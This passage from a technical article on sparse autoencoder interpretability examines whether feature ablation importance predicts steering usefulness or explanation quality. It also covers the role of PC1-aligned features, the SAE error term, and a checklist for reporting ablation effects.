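| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 0.0 | 78.7 |

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the features with the largest ablation effects were no better for steering than random ones. Excluding the PC1-aligned features from the ranking improved steering, even though the mean ablation effect of the new top 50 was six to eight times smaller. The exclusion made no difference in Gemma-2-2B, where ordinary features already filled the top of the ranking.

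In the three models where the exclusion helped, editing one feature worked almost as well as editing five (8.7, 31.8 and 4.2 percent), so the exclusion probably helped by making room in the pool for one useful feature. In GPT-2 SAEs trained with nearly the same settings, about 47 of the top 50 features were partly aligned with PC1, which left little room for a feature that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural.

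The useful features also seem to recur across seeds. When Delisle and Tan repeated the edits with the closest features in an SAE trained from another seed, success rates changed by less than half a percentage point. At least for these features, similar directions had similar effects on the model's behavior.

Excluding PC1-aligned features doesn't help in every model or task. In a version of the experiment that edited the SAE's reconstruction, the exclusion slightly lowered agreement success in Llama-3.1-8B, from 31.9 to 29.8 percent. On a name task like the one described earlier, success in GPT-2 rose from 0.4 to 12.3 percent, but no other model exceeded 3.3 percent after the exclusion. Even with PC1-aligned features excluded, a feature's importance for predicting Wikipedia text is therefore a poor guide to whether it will control a particular behavior.

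### Does importance predict a clear explanation?

Important features might be easier to interpret. Delisle and Tan showed a language model text on which each feature fires and asked it to describe the feature in one sentence. A second model then used the description to predict where the feature fires in new text. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that the second model ranks a random excerpt where the feature fires above one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

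The table compares the 100 most important features with 100 active ones chosen at random. For the first number in each pair, a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model tested them. For the second, the models swapped roles.

| Model | Most important 100 | Random 100 | Most important 100 with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.665 | 0.753 / 0.714 | 0.727 / 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 / 0.669 | 0.773 / 0.734 | 0.732 / 0.743 |
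| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.586 | 0.789 / 0.764 | 0.722 / 0.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.831 | 0.819 / 0.783 | 0.742 / 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 / 0.789 | 0.832 / 0.786 | 0.760 / 0.751 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 / 0.728 | 0.833 / 0.777 | 0.768 / 0.757 |

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, descriptions of important features were much worse than descriptions of random features at predicting when the feature fired. PC1 bypass closed most of the gap, although scores for the top features fell in Llama and Gemma-2-2B. Even with bypass, important features were usually no easier to explain than random ones from the same SAE. The scores also depend on which model plays which role, since swapping the roles raised the score for GPT-2's top features from below chance to 0.665.

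### Interpretability and usefulness across SAEs

A feature with a clear description isn't necessarily useful for steering either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on interpretability and usefulness for steering. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe features and predict where those features fire. To score steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

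The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. If we ignore ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The relationship was stronger among SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the output. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the average log-probability of the model's top few tokens changed. Most features changed it very little. Steering with the features that changed it most raised the average steering score in Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, where the maximum is 2, with similar gains in the other two models. Some of the gain may come from trying several subsets of features and keeping the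 best one for each SAE.

A causal test of single features can help find useful ones, at least when the test uses the same kind of edit as the application. Amplification is more like steering than deletion is. The experiment did not compare the two rankings directly.

Interpretability had a correlation of −0.07 with the percentage improvement from selection, so more interpretable SAEs didn't gain more from choosing better features. Wang and colleagues describe this as the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishing, but the correlation doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs had better final steering scores. All these correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a clearly described feature is more useful than an obscure one in the same SAE.

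### A comparison with the weights

Ablation measures what happens after a feature. An informal experiment on GPT-2 compared it with a measure of the computation that comes before the feature, called the local learning coefficient. The idea is to change the model's weights slightly and see how much freedom they have before the feature's activations change. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings that keep the error below ε, then for small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly as

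ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. With λ = 2, halving the permitted error leaves a quarter of the volume. With λ = 10, it leaves about a thousandth. A high coefficient means that the model needs more precisely set weights to compute the feature.

One experiment compared 500 SAE features at layer 9 with 500 random directions. The average coefficient was 60.7 for the features and 21.9 for the random directions, and a single cutoff separated the two groups with about 4 errors among the 1,000. The best ablation measure, which replaced each direction's value with its mean and recorded the KL divergence on the 16 strongest activations, made about 10 errors. Averaging over all the text separated the groups less well, as one would expect if most features matter only where they fire strongly.

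The two measures had a correlation of 0.47 across the SAE features. If the relationship is linear, one measure accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in the other. The experimenters suggest that the model may use more of its weights for features that matter more, or that SAE features which better approximate the model's true features score higher on both measures.

A measure of what comes before a feature correlates moderately with a measure of what comes after it, which is some evidence that SAE features reflect the model's own structure. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Mixtures of several SAE features would be a harder test. Because the correlation is only moderate, a large ablation effect isn't a reliable sign that the model devotes many weights to a feature.

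### What the error term hides

None of these tests can reach the SAE error term. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models choose a language, therefore uses the relative accuracy of the reconstruction,

1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

as a limit on what an analysis of features can establish. In the toy case from the first section, the activation (6.2, 4.7) has length 7.78 and the error has length 0.36, so the accuracy is about 95 percent.

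This number describes only the error's length. A short error can still affect the output a lot if the later layers are sensitive to its direction. A dominant PC1 can also inflate the accuracy. A similar calculation from the unexplained variance in Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs gives about 98 percent for the whole activation but only 43 percent for the part outside PC1.

The error term can make a feature seem more or less important than it is. In the earlier example where either of two signals was enough, suppose the SAE has learned the first signal but left the second in the error term. Subtracting the first signal from the original activation has no effect, because the second is still there. Subtracting it from the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss by 2.15 nats, because the reconstruction already lacks the second. Both measurements are correct, but only the one on the original activation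 describes the real model, and neither would show that the second signal exists.

An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests that error terms can take part in a computation. The model had to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb agrees with "girls". The experimenters replaced the error terms at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers. On a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every feature and error term replaced by its average, performance fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of the top three features in layers 16 to 21 brought it back to 1.

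The early error terms therefore seem to carry information that later layers turn into recognizable features. A researcher who removed features one by one at an early layer could find only small effects and wrongly conclude that the model had not yet begun to work out the agreement. The experiment doesn't prove that the errors act only through those later features, since restoring a feature can also bypass damage elsewhere. It also covers only one grammatical construction and only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of the total.

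### What to report with an effect

A single number can't rule out all these alternatives. The table lists what a researcher should report with it and the error each item helps rule out.

| What to report | Error it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the loss with and without the SAE, and whether the edit kept the error term | Counting the SAE's inaccuracy as the feature's effect |
| Positions: which tokens the edit changed and which the loss includes, with the first token shown separately | Mistaking damage at one position for damage throughout the text |
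| Replacement: the value used, and the result with at least one other value | Mistaking the harm from an abnormal activation for a loss of information |
| Effect where active: the firing rate and the loss per firing, including harm to later tokens | Treating a rare feature as an unused one |
| Matched random controls: other features with similar firing rates and strengths, and random edits of the same length | Crediting the feature with damage that any similar edit would cause |
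| Second seed: the effect of removing the closest feature in another SAE | Attributing an accident of SAE training to the model |
| Joint removal: the effect of removing related features together | Mistaking redundancy for lack of use, or broken cancellation for importance |

How much of this is necessary depends on the claim. The first three items are enough to support the claim that a particular edit to a particular SAE damages a model. To say that the damage is specific to the feature, a researcher also needs to measure the effect where the feature is active and run the controls, preferably on both text that fits the feature's label and text that doesn't. To say that the feature reflects the model's own computation, a researcher also needs results from the second seed and the joint removal.

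Removing features together can have about the same effect as the sum of their separate removals even when the features do not act independently. The two totals nearly matched for Qwen's top 50 features, whose contributions cancel heavily. For features aligned with PC1, a researcher should therefore not only compare the totals but also remove the PC1 part and the remaining part separately.
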